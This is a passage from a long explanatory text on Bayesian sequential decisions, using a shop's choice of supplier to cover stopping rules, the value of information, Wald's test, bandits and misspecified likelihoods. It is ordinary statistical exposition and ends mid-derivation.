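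Hawthorne calls the limit "overly cautious" and doesn't offer it as a way to plan experiments. He points out that anyone with two particular hypotheses can calculate the chances directly from their likelihoods. He means the theorem to show in advance that, for any hypotheses that predict different outcomes, enough evidence will very probably favour the true one. It covers observations of different kinds and strengths, and it still holds if people revise their priors, because it uses only likelihoods. For a shop that wants a number, the normal approximation or the exact distribution is the better choice.

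### Whether watching for the threshold biases the conclusion

Suppose two shops each have eight fails and four passes. The first ordered twelve reports in advance. The second read its reports one at a time, planning to stop when fails outnumbered passes by four, which happened at the twelfth report. Both calculate a 36% probability that the supplier is bad. Statisticians have argued for more than sixty years about whether the second shop should be less confident because it chose when to stop.

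Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, held that the rule for when to stop collecting data should not affect the conclusion drawn from the data. They considered it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". Bayes' rule supports them. The probability of the second shop's record is the probability of its twelve results times the probability that the shop would stop there, given those results. The second factor is 1 whether the supplier is good or bad, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio.

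It would not cancel if the decision to stop carried information of its own. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) therefore restricts the principle to stopping rules that provide no information about the hypothesis beyond what the data provide. If an inspector stopped visiting because of a tip that the supplier was bad, the end of the reports would itself be evidence against the supplier.

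Error statisticians judge evidence partly by how often the method that produced it would mislead. If the supplier is good, a shop that orders twelve reports has a 5.7% chance of finding a surplus of four or more, while a shop that keeps watching for a surplus of four has a 19.8% chance of eventually finding one. On this view the second shop has weaker evidence, even though its reports are identical to the first shop's. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (questionable research practices), the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that a likelihood ratio compares only how well two hypotheses fit the data and leaves out how reliable that comparison is. An earlier post on her blog, *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), says a hypothesis has not passed a stringent test if the researcher could keep trying until the data favoured it.

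The same disagreement affects ordinary significance tests. In one of Fletcher's examples, nine of twelve fruit flies have white eyes, and the question is whether white and red eyes are equally common. If the researcher planned to catch twelve flies, the probability of at least nine white-eyed ones is about 7%. If the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is about 3%. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio between any two proportions of white-eyed flies is the same under both plans.

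#### Reaching a foregone conclusion

The statistician Peter Armitage raised a harder case in a 1959 discussion with Savage, published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Suppose a researcher keeps measuring a quantity whose true value is zero until the average is two standard errors from zero. This is certain to happen eventually, and an ordinary test will then reject the true value at the 5% level. Armitage suggested that Bayesians have the same problem, because with a uniform prior, zero would then lie in the tail of their posterior distribution. Mayo adds that their 95% interval would be certain to exclude the true value.

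Savage answered that no one can be sure of sampling "until the data justifies an unjustifiable conclusion", and compared the idea to a perpetual-motion machine. In his example, an urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls, replacing each one, and hopes to push the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" above 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the ratio passes 10 only when there have been three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 27. Savage noted that on general principles this chance could not exceed 1 in 10, which is Ville's inequality again.

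For Armitage's case, Savage considered an agent with a broad prior who is deciding whether the quantity is positive or negative. Averaged over all the negative values, weighted by the prior, a determined researcher's chance of ever multiplying the odds of "positive" by 10 is at most 10%. Savage conceded that the chance is close to 1 if the true value is only just below zero, but the agent thinks such a value very unlikely.

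The uniform prior avoids this limit only because it isn't an ordinary probability distribution. Its probabilities are spread evenly over an infinite range, so they cannot add up to 1. It also gives no probability to the true value, exactly zero, so the agent has ruled out the truth before taking a measurement. Fletcher cites proofs that an agent cannot reach a foregone conclusion against a hypothesis with some prior probability if the agent's probabilities add up in the usual way, even over infinitely many possibilities. The shop meets this condition, since its two hypotheses have probabilities of 10% and 90%.

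#### High error rates short of certainty

Fletcher, following Mayo and Michael Kruse, thinks the critics' case doesn't depend on error being certain, because a high risk of error should be enough to count against an experiment. Suppose the proportion of white-eyed flies is either 0.5 or 0.6, and a researcher stops as soon as the evidence favours 0.6, or after seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, the probability that the evidence will end up favouring 0.6 is 73%. With a single fly, it would be 50%. Yet if the first fly in either experiment has white eyes, a Bayesian treats the evidence as the same.

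The 73% is less serious than it sounds, because "favours" here means any likelihood ratio above 1. When this researcher stops in favour of 0.6, the ratio is between 1.06 and 1.2, so a Bayesian who began at even odds would be only slightly misled, ending up between 51.5% and 54.5% confident of the wrong proportion. No stopping rule could give more than a 22.2% chance of reaching a ratio of 4.5 in favour of the wrong proportion. Fletcher is still right on the main point, that a Bayesian must accept that two experiments can provide equal evidence even though one was much more likely to mislead.

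Bayesians can reply that error rates describe a method over many uses, while a shop has to act on one set of reports. *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (Smith, 1977) considers a long series of problems with the same prior odds. Among the problems that produce a given likelihood ratio, the ratio of true hypotheses to false ones equals the prior odds times that likelihood ratio. Of the shops that finish with eight fails and four passes, 36% have a bad supplier, whether they ordered twelve reports or watched for the threshold.

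The stopping rule matters to someone who hears only that a shop has switched. If the shop ordered twelve reports, its surplus may have been six, eight or more, and the probability that it was right to switch is 46%. If it stopped on reaching a surplus of four, the probability is 36%. Armitage warned that anyone who did not know the stopping rule would be misled. This is correct for a reader who sees only the conclusion, but a reader who sees all the reports doesn't need the rule.

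#### Plans and intentions

Bayesians also object that error rates depend on what a researcher would have done if the data had been different. James Berger and Robert Wolpert suggested that the significance of a finished trial would have to account for the chance that the researcher would have won a grant to continue it. Mayo calls this "crazy" and says that no error statistician requires it. If a trial had a planned sample of 100 and reached a P-value of 0.02, that value stands, because it depends on the sampling plan the researcher actually followed, not on what they might have been tempted to do after a disappointing result.

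Another problem is finding out what the plan was. Savage recalled learning the stopping-rule principle in 1952 from the statistician George Barnard, who argued that people judging an experiment cannot know the experimenter's private intentions. Savage was never comfortable with this argument, though he came to think the principle obviously right.

By 1959 Barnard had narrowed his claim. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant to a choice between fully specified hypotheses, but he thought it was relevant when a researcher asks whether data agree with a single hypothesis and has no definite alternative in mind. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would look at how long this took and treat a long wait as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternatives in this example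 were quite well specified, since any real effect would presumably raise the score, and probably only slightly.

The shop's problem is the kind Barnard and Savage agreed on, because the supplier is either good or bad and the failure rates are known. Their argument doesn't apply to a shop whose supplier is neither. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, a defence of the Bayesian position, warns that if the truth lies exactly midway between two hypotheses, the odds between them wander without settling, and a patient researcher can wait until they favour whichever one he likes. A shop whose supplier failed exactly half its inspections would switch back and forth forever.

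## Deciding whether to act at the switch or keep observing

A shop whose surplus of fails has just reached four puts the probability of "bad" at 36%, slightly above its threshold of 1/3. On the current evidence it should prefer switching to staying, but it may do better to wait for more reports. If it can choose again every period and free reports keep coming, it should switch at once. If it can choose only once and further reports are cheap, it should keep observing. It should also wait if leaving the supplier would end the reports, because staying then provides information as well as goods.

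| Situation | Surplus of fails at which to switch | Probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The shop chooses again each period, and reports are free | 4 | 36% |
| The shop chooses once, and each report costs 0.005 | 11 | 91% |
| Reports end when the shop leaves, and a payoff one report later is worth 1% less | 9 | 81% |

### When the shop can choose again

In the example so far, the inspector reports on the old supplier whichever one the shop uses, and the shop can go back at no cost. Today's choice therefore doesn't affect what the shop will know or be able to do tomorrow. Waiting past the threshold would only lower its expected payoff in the meantime. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) also concludes that an agent who can study one project while using another should always use whichever project has the higher expected payoff at that moment.

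A fee for changing supplier would be a reason to wait. A shop that switches at a surplus of four has an 88% chance of switching back at some point, so it would probably pay the fee more than once.

### What information is worth when the shop chooses once

Suppose instead that the shop must sign a long contract with one of the two suppliers. The payoffs of 3, 0 and 2 now cover the whole contract, and the shop can order reports before it signs.

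With no inspection reports, the agent keeps its supplier and expects a payoff of 2.7. If it could learn for certain which kind of supplier it had, it would keep a good one and leave a bad one, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2, and no number of inspections can be worth more.

A batch of one, two or three reports has no value, because even three fails leave the probability of "bad" at 27.3%, and the shop would still sign with its present supplier. A batch of four can change the decision only if all four are fails, which has a probability of 3.6%. Switching is then worth 2 and staying is worth 1.92, so the batch is worth 0.036 × 0.08, or about 0.003.

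The shop could instead read reports one at a time and sign with the other supplier as soon as fails outnumber passes by four. Even if the reports were free and never ran out, this plan would gain the shop only 0.022 on average. Among a thousand shops, 100 would switch correctly and gain 2 each, but 178 would switch wrongly and lose 1 each. The losses nearly cancel the gains because the two actions are almost equally good at the threshold.

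A shop that chooses once should therefore collect more evidence before it leaves. Suppose it signs with the other supplier at a surplus of eight fails, when "bad" has a probability of 74%, and with its present supplier if passes get four ahead, when that probability is 2.1%. These limits are illustrative, not optimal. A bad supplier has an 80.9% chance of reaching the upper limit first, and a good one has a 3.2% chance. The plan gains

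0.1 × 0.809 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.032 × 1 = 0.133

Before subtracting the cost of reports, the plan has an expected gain of 0.133, which is two thirds of the value of perfect information. It takes an average of 28.5 reports with a bad supplier and 18.1 with a good one, or about 19.1 overall. The plan is therefore worthwhile only if each report costs less than 0.133 / 19.1, or about 0.007.

A batch of 19 reports ordered in advance would be worth only 0.066, half as much as the sequential plan, which uses the same number on average. The shop would pay for all 19 even when the first few settled the matter, and could not order more when 19 were not enough. No batch of any size covers its cost if a report costs more than about 0.0035. The best sequential plan can never do worse than the best batch because, as QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* explains, ordering a fixed number is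 itself a sequential plan. QuantEcon traces the problem to a US Navy captain in the Second World War who doubted the fixed-sample rule the Navy had ordered him to use for test-firing two designs of a weapon.

### Good's theorem on free information

None of these values is negative before the cost of the reports is subtracted. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Free information raises expected utility whenever there is some probability that it will change the action.

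The proof compares two averages. An agent who ignores an observation takes the same action whatever the result. An agent who uses it can still take that action after every result, but can also choose a better one where there is one. In symbols, with *e* for the result and *a* for the action,

average over e of [max over a of EU(a | e)] ≥ max over a of [average over e of EU(a | e)]

The left-hand side is the value of observing first, and the right-hand side is the value of acting now. The two sides are equal for three reports on the shop's supplier, because staying is best after every possible result.

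Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. An owner who would panic and drop the supplier after a single fail should not read a single report:

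0.1 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.24

The observation must also not change the payoffs. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader must choose between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is takes no money or effort, but it would spoil the novel.

In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent's own choice is evidence. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no information about them, and you are sure she is right. Someone who saw her do it offers you a note naming the box, which you think is 90% likely to be accurate. Without the note, you expect to win $1. If you read it, you will follow it, so you expect to win only 90 cents. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which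 values an action partly for what it reveals about the world. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, at least under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide.

However, the agent need not learn any fact for certain. Skyrms's only requirement for the learning itself is that the agent trusts the probabilities it will end up with. For example, given that its later probability for a hypothesis will be 70%, its present probability must also be 70%. The shop meets this condition because its probability of "bad" will be 14.3% after the next report only if that report is a fail, and its present probability of "bad" given a fail is 14.3%. The same holds for a pass and 6.9%.

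A shop that chooses once, gets reports for free and loses nothing by waiting therefore never has a reason to stop collecting them. In practice reports cost something, and the shop has to compare that cost with what it expects to gain from them.

### Whether to buy a single report

The simplest case allows only one report, which lowers the agent's payoff by *T*. Pauker and Kassirer solved this problem for medicine in 1980. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

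The shop can find the lower threshold by comparing two plans: staying whatever happens, and buying a report and switching if it is a fail. The report helps if the supplier is bad and fails, which gains *B*, and hurts if the supplier is good and fails, which loses *C*. The shop pays *T* either way. The plans are equal when the odds of "bad" are

[P(fail | good) × C + T] / [P(fail | bad) × B − T]

For the upper threshold, the alternative is to switch at once. A report then helps if a good supplier passes and hurts if a bad one does, so the odds are

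[P(pass | good) × C − T] / [P(pass | bad) × B + T]

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives both formulas from the expected costs of treating, testing and doing neither.

With *B* = 2, *C* = 1 and a free report, the shop's thresholds are odds of 1/3 and 3/4, or probabilities of 25% and 42.9%. If a report costs 0.05, the thresholds move to 28.1% and 39.3%. At a cost of about 0.133, they meet at the ordinary threshold, a probability of 1/3.

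The shop starts at 10%, outside the range, so it should pay nothing for a single report. A more accurate inspector would change this. If bad suppliers failed 90% of inspections and good ones 10%, a free report would be worth having at any starting probability between 5.3% and 81.8%. At 10%, it would be worth 0.09.

The framework never became as popular with doctors as the rule for updating a diagnosis. In *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the need to quantify every cost and benefit in advance.

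### Why looking one step ahead can go wrong

A plan to order several reports can have value even when the next report alone has none. At 10%, one report alone is worth nothing, but the plan with limits at eight fails and four passes is worth 0.133 before costs. A shop that bought another report only when that report alone was worth its price would stop immediately, even if a report cost a millionth.

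The one-step rule also stops too soon after the switch. These are the values of one further report at different surpluses, before its cost:

| Surplus of fails | Probability of "bad" | Value of one report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.036 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 0.096 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0 |

One report can change the action only when the surplus is three or four. A report is most useful at four, just after the shop's preference has switched, because a pass would keep the shop from leaving a supplier that is probably good. At five, the probability would stay above 1/3 even after a pass, so the action would not change.

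Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information need not show diminishing returns, even when observations are independent given each hypothesis. They give the same intuition, that an agent may need several observations before it changes its action. When returns do diminish in the required way, choosing the best next observation at each step achieves at least about 63% of the best possible value, but decision problems like the shop's have no such guarantee.

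The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how one measures the amount, and proposes a measure under which returns always diminish. But the shop pays for each report, and its first three are worth nothing on any measure.

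One remedy is to consider several observations at a time. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example with two items, one known to be worth 1 and the other with an uncertain value that the agent can measure only very noisily. A single measurement is not worth making, so the one-step rule stops at once. But the value gained per extra measurement rises until the third and then falls, and measuring several times in a row is worthwhile. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that designers of medical software nevertheless assumed only one more test would follow, because the exact calculation has to cover every possible sequence of tests and soon becomes unmanageable. Their method approximates the combined evidence from many tests by using the statistical properties of large samples.

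Looking one step ahead is sometimes enough to decide whether to keep observing. Suppose a check has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the supplier's kind, whichever kind it is, and otherwise shows nothing. One check is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the shop. A blank result leaves the shop where it started, so if a check costs less than 0.01, the shop should keep buying checks until one reveals the supplier's kind. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives the general condition for search problems, which is that once one more step is not worth its cost, no later result can make a further step worthwhile. The inspections don't meet this condition, because a report worth nothing at 10% becomes worth 0.036 after three fails.

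The condition is not sufficient for every stopping problem. In an example from the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, a player tosses a fair coin and may stop after any toss. The prize after *n* heads in a row is 2ⁿ × 2n/(n + 1), but a single tail reduces it to zero permanently. One more toss always raises the expected prize, so a player who looks only one step ahead keeps tossing until a tail comes up and is certain to win nothing.

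### Finding the best limits by reasoning backwards

The reliable method works backward from the last report the shop could buy. Suppose each report costs 0.005 and the shop has a surplus of five, where switching is worth 0.373 more than staying. If the shop can buy only one more report, it should switch now, because that report cannot change its action.

If it may buy two, it must first work out what it would do after one. A fail would take the surplus to six, and it would switch, gaining 0.676 over staying. A pass would take the surplus to four. There, switching at once gains 0.08, while buying the last report gains 0.176 on average, or 0.171 after its cost, so the shop would buy it. Looking back from these two results, and using the 49.2% probability of a fail, the shop values the first report at

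0.492 × 0.676 + 0.508 × 0.171 − 0.005 = 0.414

This beats 0.373, so the shop should keep observing. The same reasoning extends to three reports, four, and more. Each extension can only widen the range in which the shop observes, and the limits eventually settle at 11 fails ahead and 3 passes ahead.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, worked out this approach for an agent who can stop and act or pay to continue. They first found the best procedure with a limit on the number of observations, then the best one without a limit, according to the contents page reproduced in Parmigiani's *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012). The textbook chapter *Stopping* credits them with the backward method that became the basis of dynamic programming, the general technique for solving a sequence of decisions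 from last to first.

Without a cap there is no last report to start from, but the shop faces the same problem whenever it returns to the same probability. Let *J(p)* be the smallest expected loss it can achieve at probability *p*, compared with knowing the supplier's kind for free. Staying loses 2 if the supplier is bad, switching loses 1 if it is good, and a report costs *c*, so

J(p) = the smallest of 2p, 1 − p, and c + average J(next p)

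*J* appears on both sides of the equation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* solves this kind of equation by guessing the expected loss from continuing, using the right-hand side to improve the guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing.

QuantEcon also proves that the best rule always has this form, with one limit on each side. At a probability of 0, staying loses nothing, while observing costs *c* and cannot help. As the probability rises towards 1/3, the loss from staying grows linearly, while the loss from observing follows a curve that can only bend downwards. The line starts below the curve and can cross it only once. The same argument, starting from a probability of 1, gives a single limit for switching. If a report is too expensive, the line and curve never cross, and the shop should act at once whatever the probability.

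For the shop, the best limits at four prices are:

| Cost per report | Switch when fails lead by | Probability of "bad" | Stay when passes lead by | Probability of "bad" | Average reports | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 98.6% | 7 | 0.6% | 39 | 0.148 |
| 0.002 | 14 | 97.0% | 5 | 1.4% | 28 | 0.115 |
| 0.005 | 11 | 90.6% | 3 | 3.2% | 16 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 81.0% | 1 | 6.9% | 5 | 0.007 |

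If each report costs 0.005, the illustrative limits of eight and four would gain 0.038 after costs, while the best pair would gain 0.052. If each report costs more than about 0.011, no pair of limits would give a net gain to a shop that starts at 10%, so it should sign with its present supplier without ordering any reports.

The limits depend on the loss from making an observation relative to the loss from a mistake. In QuantEcon's example, either mistake carries a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25, and the agent stops observing when the probability falls to 25.6% or rises to 79.4%. Raising the loss from either mistake to 100 moves the limits to about 5% and 95%.

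### The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem

Because the prior is fixed, limits on the probability are also limits on the likelihood ratio, so the shop's best rule is a case of Wald's test with two thresholds. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any other test of the same two hypotheses whose two error probabilities are no higher needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. QuantEcon explains that their proof reverses the shop's reasoning by starting from the thresholds. For any pair of thresholds, some combination of losses and cost per observation makes Wald's test the best Bayesian rule. A test that needed fewer observations on average, with error probabilities no higher, would contradict this.

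With the shop's illustrative limits, the chance of keeping a bad supplier is 19.1% and the chance of leaving a good one is 3.2%. By the theorem, any plan with these error rates needs an average of at least 28.5 reports for a bad supplier and 18.1 for a good one. Which error rates the shop should aim for depends on its prior, its payoffs and the price of a report, so the theorem alone can't determine them.

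The theorem also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the supplier fails half its inspections, the illustrative plan takes 32 reports on average, more than for either a good or a bad supplier. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, notes that when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, Wald's test can need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss studied tests that limit this worst case. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) gives figures for deciding whether a proportion is 0.3 or 0.5 with 5% error rates. The largest expected number of observations, over all true proportions, is 50.8 for Wald's test and 45.2 for a test designed to reduce it.

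Wald's test has no maximum number of observations, so a shop that must sign by a certain date needs a different rule. That rule's limits depend on how many reports remain. With one free report left, the shop should wait only at a surplus of three or four. *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control* (2025) finds that the classical solution still largely holds when the agent can also pay to receive information faster, but predicts that a deadline would fundamentally change the problem.

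### When leaving ends the reports

Suppose the shop can again choose a supplier every period, but the inspector reports only on the one the shop is using. The other supplier is worth 2 for certain, so the shop learns nothing more after switching to it. Statisticians call this a one-armed bandit, after the slot machine, because the player learns about the uncertain arm only by pulling it.

Once the shop leaves, it never returns, because it gets no new reports that could change its decision. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, prove this for a broad class of ways of weighting later payoffs against earlier ones. A false switch is therefore permanent, and staying has extra value because the shop keeps getting reports.

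Suppose a payoff one report later is worth 1% less to the shop. If it leaves when fails first lead by *a*, its expected gain compared with never leaving is proportional to

φᵃ × [0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 × (2/3)ᵃ]

The bracket balances the gain from leaving a bad supplier against the loss from leaving a good one. A good supplier reaches the limit with probability (2/3)ᵃ. φ is the average factor by which discounting shrinks a payoff while a bad supplier's surplus rises by one. The reasoning used for the average wait gives φ = 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4φ²), so φ is 0.956. A higher *a* makes the agent less likely to leave a good supplier but slower to leave a bad one. Trying each whole number shows that the best *a* is nine, at which "bad" has a probability of 81%.

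This patient shop takes an average of 45 reports to leave a bad supplier, instead of 20, but has only a 2.6% chance of ever leaving a good one. If a payoff one report later were worth 10% less, the best surplus would be six, at a probability of 56%. The less the shop values later payoffs, the less the extra information is worth to it, and the closer it should stay to the ordinary threshold.

Lizzeri and colleagues connect this case to the one with free reports. In their model, news about a project settles its quality for certain, and arrives at some average rate λ while the agent uses the project. When the agent uses a safe alternative instead, news still arrives, at the lower rate (1 − α)λ. With α = 0 the agent learns equally fast either way, and with α = 1 it learns only from the project it uses. If *r* is the discount rate, a good project pays R_H, a bad one pays nothing and the safe alternative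 pays R_L, the agent should use the uncertain project whenever its probability of being good is above

(r + λ(1 − α)) R_L / [(r + λ) R_H − λα R_L]

The shop's payoffs fit, with R_H = 3 and R_L = 2. Suppose decisive news arrives once a year on average and the shop discounts the future by 10% a year. If news arrives equally fast with either supplier, the shop should leave when the probability of "bad" passes 1/3, as before. If leaving halves the rate of news, the shop should wait until that probability passes 48%. If leaving stops the news, it should wait until 85%.

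They also find that an agent who can always learn something about the project it is not using eventually settles on the better one, while an agent in the one-armed bandit problem can abandon a good project permanently. Separating learning from use is most valuable to moderately patient agents, because a very patient agent loses little by learning through use and a very impatient one places little value on what it learns.

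The bandit can include a cost for each change of supplier. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* shows that, with a fixed number of trials, the best plan still has two familiar features: an agent who moves to the known option stays there, and an agent whose latest trial of the uncertain option succeeded tries it again. The shop should therefore never leave its supplier right after a pass.

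## When the likelihoods are unknown, wrong or shared

The count of 20 reports assumes that bad suppliers fail exactly 60% of inspections and good ones exactly 40%, and that no two reports share an error. A real shop might have to guess all three. Some wrong guesses only delay its decision, while others make it keep a bad supplier forever or permanently leave a good one.

### When the shop does not know how often bad suppliers fail

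Suppose the shop has long records on good suppliers, which fail 40% of inspections, but has never had a bad one. It has no single number to use for P(fail | bad). What it can do is spread its belief over the possible failure rates, work out how probable each rate makes the whole record, and average:

P(f fails and p passes | bad) = average over q of qᶠ(1 − q)ᵖ

Here *q* is the failure rate, and the average weights each rate by how probable the shop thinks it is. Dividing this average by 0.4ᶠ × 0.6ᵖ gives the Bayes factor, the number by which the record multiplies the odds. It is used in the same way as the likelihood ratio.

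The shop has to average over the possible fail rates for the whole record at once, not separately for each report. Suppose it thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for a bad supplier. The average rate is 50%, so the first fail multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. That fail also makes high rates more plausible, so the shop now expects a bad supplier to fail the next inspection with probability 2/3. A second fail therefore multiplies the odds by 1.67, a third by 1.88 and a fourth by 2. Together, the four fails multiply the odds by 7.8, whereas averaging separately for each report would give only 1.25⁴, or 2.4.

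Long runs of fails are unusual, though, and on a more typical record the uncertainty means the agent needs many more inspections. The next table compares the two factors when a supplier fails exactly 60% of its inspections.

| Reports | Fails | Factor if the shop knows the rate is 60% | Factor if any rate is equally plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.25 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 12 | 5.06 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 18 | 11.4 | 2.49 |
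| 40 | 24 | 25.6 | 4.89 |

The shop needs a factor of 4.5 to switch, which it reaches on this record after 20 reports if it knows the rate but only after about 40 if it doesn't. It takes longer when the rate is unknown because most of the rates in the average predicted the record badly, which lowers the average. As the number of reports n grows, the range of rates that fit them narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio between the two columns grows in proportion to √n. The shop still switches eventually because the factor grows exponentially.

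Anything the shop knows about the rate shortens the delay. If it is sure that bad suppliers fail more often than good ones, it can rule out every rate below 40%, and the factor from the same kind of record passes 4.5 after 30 to 35 reports. If the only possible rates are 50%, 60% and 70%, each equally likely, the averaged factor is always at least a third of the factor for the true rate. With a true rate of 60%, the shop will therefore have switched by the time fails lead by seven, which takes 35 reports on average. In general, a shop that gave the true rate a weight of *w* loses at most ln(1/w) nats of evidence by not knowing the rate.

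Instead of averaging, the shop can also show how the Bayes factor depends on the failure rate it assumes for bad suppliers. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting a whole curve instead of a single factor. For 12 fails and 8 passes, the factor is 3.4 if the assumed rate is 50%, 5.1 at 60% and 3.2 at 70%. It exceeds 4.5 only for rates between about 55% and 65%, so a shop that switched because of this record would be relying heavily on its assumed rate.

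### Evidence that a supplier is no different

Not knowing the rate slows the shop even more when the supplier is good. Take again the shop that thinks every rate equally plausible for a bad supplier, and suppose the record matches the true rate exactly:

| Reports | Odds factor for "bad" if 60% fail | Odds factor for "good" if 40% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 405 | 8 |
| 200 | 955,000 | 12 |

Doubling the record turns strong evidence into overwhelming evidence if the supplier fails 60% of inspections, but barely matters if it fails 40%. The hypothesis "bad" includes rates such as 39% and 41%, which predict a good supplier's record almost as well as 40% does. "Bad" is penalised only because the shop spread its belief over many other rates, and that penalty grows as √n. If the shop had known that bad suppliers fail 60% of inspections, the first 100 reports would have favoured "good" by a factor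 of 3,325.

According to Datta and colleagues, the factor in favour of a true alternative typically grows exponentially with the number of observations, n, while the factor in favour of a true "no difference" hypothesis grows only as √n. This holds whenever the alternative's prior is continuous and positive at the exact value specified by the "no difference" hypothesis. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that many standard Bayesian methods are therefore only slightly better than ordinary significance tests at summarising evidence for no difference.

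The remedy is to give rates close to 40% little or no weight under "bad". One family of priors that Datta and colleagues study falls to zero in proportion to the squared distance from the "no difference" value, so the evidence grows as n^1.5 instead of n^0.5. Another family, the inverse-moment priors, falls to zero much faster, and the evidence then grows exponentially in √n. In one of their examples, 100 measurements average one standard error above zero. These measurements favour "no effect" by about 5 nats, or 150 to 1, over an inverse-moment prior with peaks half a standard deviation either side of zero, but by only 1 nat if the peaks are at 0.12 standard deviations.

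More simply, the shop can call a supplier bad only if it fails at least half its inspections. Each report from a good supplier will then add at least 0.020 nats on average in the supplier's favour, and the evidence will again grow exponentially.

### Bad suppliers that are almost good

If "bad" covers every rate above 40%, some bad suppliers are very hard to detect. The simple formula gives about 7,200 reports for a shop that knows the rate is 41%, and about 720,000 for one that knows it is 40.1%. A shop that doesn't know the rate needs more, and Theorem 3.2 of Agrawal and colleagues shows how many more.

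The theorem covers the same kind of rule as the earlier limit of ln(1/α)/D for a single known alternative, where *D* is the mean log-likelihood ratio and α, here below one half, is the highest acceptable probability of a false switch. The rule must be sure to leave a bad supplier eventually, whatever its failure rate. Now take a series of alternatives ever closer to "good", each with a *D* about e² times smaller than the last. For all but a vanishing share of them, the expected count is at least of the order of

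(1/D) × ln ln(1/D)

The extra factor is needed because how close the supplier is to "good" is unknown. A rule must have a real chance of switching at around a million reports to catch a supplier for which *D* is a millionth, and again at around a billion reports to catch one for which *D* is a billionth. Each of these windows adds some risk of a false switch. If the expected count were always the same multiple of 1/D, the risk in every window would stay above some fixed positive amount, and over enough windows the total would exceed α. The multiple therefore has to grow as *D* shrinks, so that the risks fall fast enough to have a finite sum, and a factor of ln ln(1/D) is just enough.

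R. H. Farrell proved a result of this kind in 1964 for standard one-parameter families of distributions. Agrawal and colleagues extend it to hypotheses that don't specify such a family, and they show that it requires some conditions. The alternatives must approach a common version of "good", as the shop's do, since a good supplier always fails 40%. In their counterexample, the first observation reveals which of many pairs of hypotheses applies. The tester then has only one alternative to consider, so the extra factor disappears.

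The factor ln ln(1/D) hardly matters in practice. As the failure rate falls from 41% to 40.1%, 1/D rises a hundredfold, but ln ln(1/D) rises only from 2.1 to 2.6. The theorem also gives only the order of growth, so the shop can't use it to calculate how many observations it needs. And a supplier that fails 40.1% of inspections would presumably be worth almost as much as a good one, so the shop loses little by never catching it.

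### When the assumed failure rates are wrong

A shop that is unsure of the rate can allow for its ignorance. A shop that is confident and mistaken has a worse problem. Let T be the true distribution of reports, which may match neither hypothesis. The shop still adds ln[P(outcome | bad) / P(outcome | good)] for each report, but the outcomes now occur with the probabilities in T, so the true average is

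Σ T(outcome) × ln[P(outcome | bad) / P(outcome | good)]

Multiplying and dividing by T(outcome) inside the logarithm splits this into two familiar pieces:

true average = D(T ‖ good) − D(T ‖ bad)

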